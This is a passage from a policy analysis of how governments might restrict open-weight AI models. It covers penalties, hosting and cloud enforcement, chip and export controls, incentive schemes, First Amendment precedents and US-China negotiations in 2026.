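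Daily fines, such as the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day, suit a service that a company keeps running. They work less well for open weights because a developer could post the weights for one day and take them down, and other people would go on sharing copies. A large one-off penalty, or a court order issued before the planned release date, would work better.

A commission's refusal to allow a release can't prevent a leak like the one that made the weights of Meta's LLaMA public. Publishing the refusal might even make theft more likely, since thieves would learn that the model was worth stealing. A commission that refuses a release should therefore also require the developer to guard the weights.

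### Hosting sites, cloud providers and business users

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still act against the companies that help people get and run the model. MacCarthy points out that a US ban could apply to Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But removing a model from Hugging Face would mainly stop casual users, since copies would remain elsewhere.

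Finding every copy is difficult too. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file. But any change to the weights changes the hash, so this method fails if someone has fine-tuned or compressed the model. The site could look for weights similar to the banned ones, but it would have to check millions of models.

Cloud providers matter most for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, its weights take up

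2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most people would have to rent. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. Enforcement through cloud companies would therefore restrict Kimi K3 far more than a small model, and it would weaken as developers fit more ability into smaller models.

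A cloud company that sells access to a particular model knows which model its customers are using and can withdraw it. A company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know what its customers run on them. It could inspect their files, but hospitals and banks would object strongly. It could instead ask customers to declare what they run, but criminals would lie. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests giving auditors anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. These reports might expose a secret training run on thousands of chips, but probably not somebody running a downloaded model on 18.

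Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that Washington was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Cautious hosts might drop every Chinese model unless the order named the ones that had failed a test. That would be very disruptive, because Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Just Security.

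Rules are easy to enforce on business and government users, but these are mostly not the people the rules need to stop. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that around the start of November the US government told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers. An order like this can protect agencies from a model with hidden flaws, but it doesn't affect a criminal who downloads the same model.

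### Chips

Chip controls work much earlier, by limiting which models a foreign developer can train, and do little about weights that are already public. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released highly competitive open models, because developers can also improve their algorithms and designs. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* explains that by the time of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Washington had eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, but kept strict limits on the most advanced ones.

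A chip ban slows safe models as much as dangerous ones. Belfield proposes a more selective version, in which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI. Regulators would have few suppliers to watch, because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each nuclear-related product under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

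This would give other countries some influence over a foreign developer before it trained a model. But Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power, and he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

### Where export controls on weights stop working

Export controls are government rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). American controls have so far not covered public weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control on the weights of certain closed models, but that control excluded models whose weights are public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exclusion to the difficulty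 of containing published weights, and adds that the Commerce Department isn't enforcing the control on closed models.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two closed models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 openly the next day. The administration lifted the order nearly three weeks after issuing it, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

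*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government also got extra safeguards and may have lifted the order for that reason. GLM-5.2 also wasn't a full substitute, since it was months behind the best closed models at hacking.

The order's legal basis was uncertain too. The Harvard Law Review explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. When someone abroad prompts the model and gets an answer, the weights stay on American servers, so it is unclear whether the company has exported anything. A second article in Lawfare suggests that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology even if access to the model doesn't.

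Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few companies can block everyone else. The entries below show one way to apply that principle to each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Who could block access | Likely effect of an export control |
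| --- | --- | --- |
| Private weights | The developer | Strong, since sending the file abroad is clearly an export |
| Hosted service | The developer | Strong in practice, though the law is unsettled |
| Moment of publication | The developer, until it uploads the file | Strong only if the developer publishes to nobody |
| Public copies | Nobody | Very weak |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers | Limits future training, with little effect on existing small models |

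Export controls are awkward to apply at publication because a public download can't reliably exclude foreigners. A control on an American open-weight model would therefore keep it from Americans too. According to a Just Security article on export bans, developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The control also wouldn't apply to a Chinese company publishing its own model from China. If the restriction covered only American developers, users abroad would probably turn to Chinese models, as the other Just Security article predicts.

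### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

Opponents of a ban argue that attackers would ignore it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says a US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety testing of models from any country, rather than a ban on Chinese models as a group. MacCarthy thinks tests mean little unless the government can ban a model that fails. He replies to Peng that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, although some people break those laws. He argues that if a ban drove a dangerous model underground, ordinary users would find it unattractive, and even criminals would have more trouble getting and running it.

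His comparisons vary in quality. A gun is a physical object that someone has to make and smuggle, whereas copying weights costs almost nothing. Copyright infringement is a closer match but not a very reassuring one, because pirated films are easy to find. Laws against child sexual abuse material have much wider international support than a ban on a useful AI model would have.

Peng and MacCarthy could both be right, because they are talking about different users. A ban might deter most of the people who would misuse a model casually, but few of the professionals.

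| Type of user | Number before | Share deterred | Number after | Harm per user | Harm before | Harm after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual | 9,000 | 80% | 1,800 | 1 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Moderately skilled | 900 | 40% | 540 | 20 | 18,000 | 10,800 |
| Professional | 100 | 5% | 95 | 500 | 50,000 | 47,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,435 | | 77,000 | 60,100 |

The ban cuts the number of people misusing the model by 76% but the harm by only 22%. Hacking might follow this pattern, since a few skilled groups can do most of the damage. A ban on the software might reduce harm far more in the case of sexual images made without consent, where casual users probably do much of the harm.

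MacCarthy argues from analogies and gives no data on how people use banned models. A fall in downloads wouldn't settle the matter, since legitimate users would leave first. These kinds of evidence would help more:

| Evidence | Result that would favour Peng | Result that would favour MacCarthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models on computers that police seize | The banned model is as common as before | Offenders have switched to weaker models |
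| Trials in which novices try to obtain and run a banned model | Most succeed within an hour or two | Most give up or download a fake |
| Prices that criminals charge for access to the model | They stay low | They rise sharply |
| Attacks in similar countries with and without a ban | No clear difference | Fewer attacks using the model where it is illegal |

Researchers would also need to know which model offenders used instead. If the best legal model is nearly as dangerous as the banned one, even a well-enforced ban won't prevent much harm.

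### Alternatives to prohibition

A government could instead reward developers for meeting a standard. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade with the leading American laboratories. The laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against security threats and the distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk evaluations.

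A commission could run those evaluations, and a company that broke the deal would lose its antitrust protection, so the government wouldn't have to ban anything. The offer wouldn't appeal to a company that didn't want to cooperate with its rivals, and it would have little appeal for Z.AI or Moonshot. The promised schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass models on time. Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who already accuses the largest laboratories of forming a cartel, would presumably dislike the antitrust protection.

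The Manhattan Institute's plan doesn't protect developers from lawsuits by people their models harm. Congress could separately offer that protection to any developer whose model met a release standard. Open-weight developers might value it highly, since they can't control how other people use their models. But a developer could learn of a new danger after passing the tests and release the model anyway, so the protection should lapse if the developer conceals or ignores evidence of a new danger.

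Government money is another possible reward. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models met them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the companies. He thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars, partly because investors are wary of companies that give their main product away.

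A rough calculation suggests why the sum is so large. If a model costs $500 million to develop and has a 40% chance of meeting the criteria, a developer with no other income needs a payment of at least $1,250 million (500 ÷ 0.4) to break even on average. At that price, $20 billion would pay for 16 models.

Hedlin also proposes that some federal agencies favour secure American open-weight models when they buy AI, and he suggests that closed-model companies sell open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Training on those outputs could pass on dangerous skills as well as useful ones, so the safety criteria would have to include worst-case tests. Subsidies could attract legitimate users to safer models, but an attacker would still choose whichever model helped most.

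MacCarthy prefers to make compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling or offering any model in the American market. This would put real pressure on a foreign company with many paying American customers, but less on one that gives its weights away and earns little from American users.

The American companies that host the model earn money from it, though, and could submit it for testing themselves because they already have the weights. If ten hosts shared a $5 million review, each would pay $500,000. The test would come after publication, but its result could still determine whether most American businesses used the model.

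### Is publishing weights protected speech?

In the United States, a commission with the power to forbid publication would probably face legal challenges. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that block publication before it happens. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

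The closest precedents concern encryption software, which Americans once needed a licence to export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas, though they stressed that much software isn't expressive. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

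In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security interests could outweigh that protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that barred a website from posting it because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The court upheld the order even though copies were already on many other sites.

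These cases are hard to apply to model weights. A programmer can read source code, but nobody can follow an argument by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do learn from studying weights, and a developer can express opinions through the way it trains a model to answer. If courts followed *Corley*, a commission would have a better chance of defending a refusal based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks than one based on the political opinions it expresses.

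The commission's procedures would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the law didn't protect the film. The court has since relaxed these requirements for permit systems that ignore content, so they might not apply to model weights. A cautious commission would follow them anyway, so it couldn't automatically refuse a release when it missed a deadline.

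The burden of proof could decide many cases, because whichever side has to prove its case will lose when test results are as inconclusive as those of the fictional company Alder.

Hugging Face or its users could challenge on First Amendment grounds an order to remove Chinese weights. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but also that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. The government might win if it had a convincing national-security reason, judging by the court's 2025 decision to uphold the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

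### What international talks have produced

To deal with developers outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China. He notes that the United States and China already work together against child sexual abuse networks and online scam centres, despite their other disputes.

Open-weight models seem to have been on the US-China agenda early. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for the May summit, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026). After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from obtaining "these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Taken literally, that aim is hard to reconcile with any publication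 of powerful models' weights.

The public statements that followed were much vaguer. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that on 23 July the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including the United States and China, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", a phrase a developer could cite in support of almost any release.

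In September, Bessent proposed that the U.S. and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. He had met China's vice premier in New York that week (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The governments then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of 17 November, they hadn't publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

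Two days later, at an APEC meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent afterwards announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As far as the public announcements show, the autumn's talks produced no limit on open weights, no shared test and no promise to give notice before a release.

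Countries without frontier developers also have a stake in the outcome. Roytburg reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the council that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. Countries without frontier developers might accept a narrow test for biological weapons more readily than a general standard written in Washington.

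Hedlin argues that an agreement between the United States and China would be easier if both countries published frontier open-weight models, because each would then be restricting its own companies. Otherwise China might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Since Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.2, the United States has had at least one strong open-weight model of its own.

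A limited agreement could require both countries to test their own models for a short list of dangers before publication. Each government would enforce this on its own developers while the weights were still private, when enforcement works best. Each could also check the other's compliance by downloading its published models and repeating the tests, which is impossible with closed weights. However, it would discover a violation only after the model was public, so the checks couldn't undo that release, though they might deter later violations.
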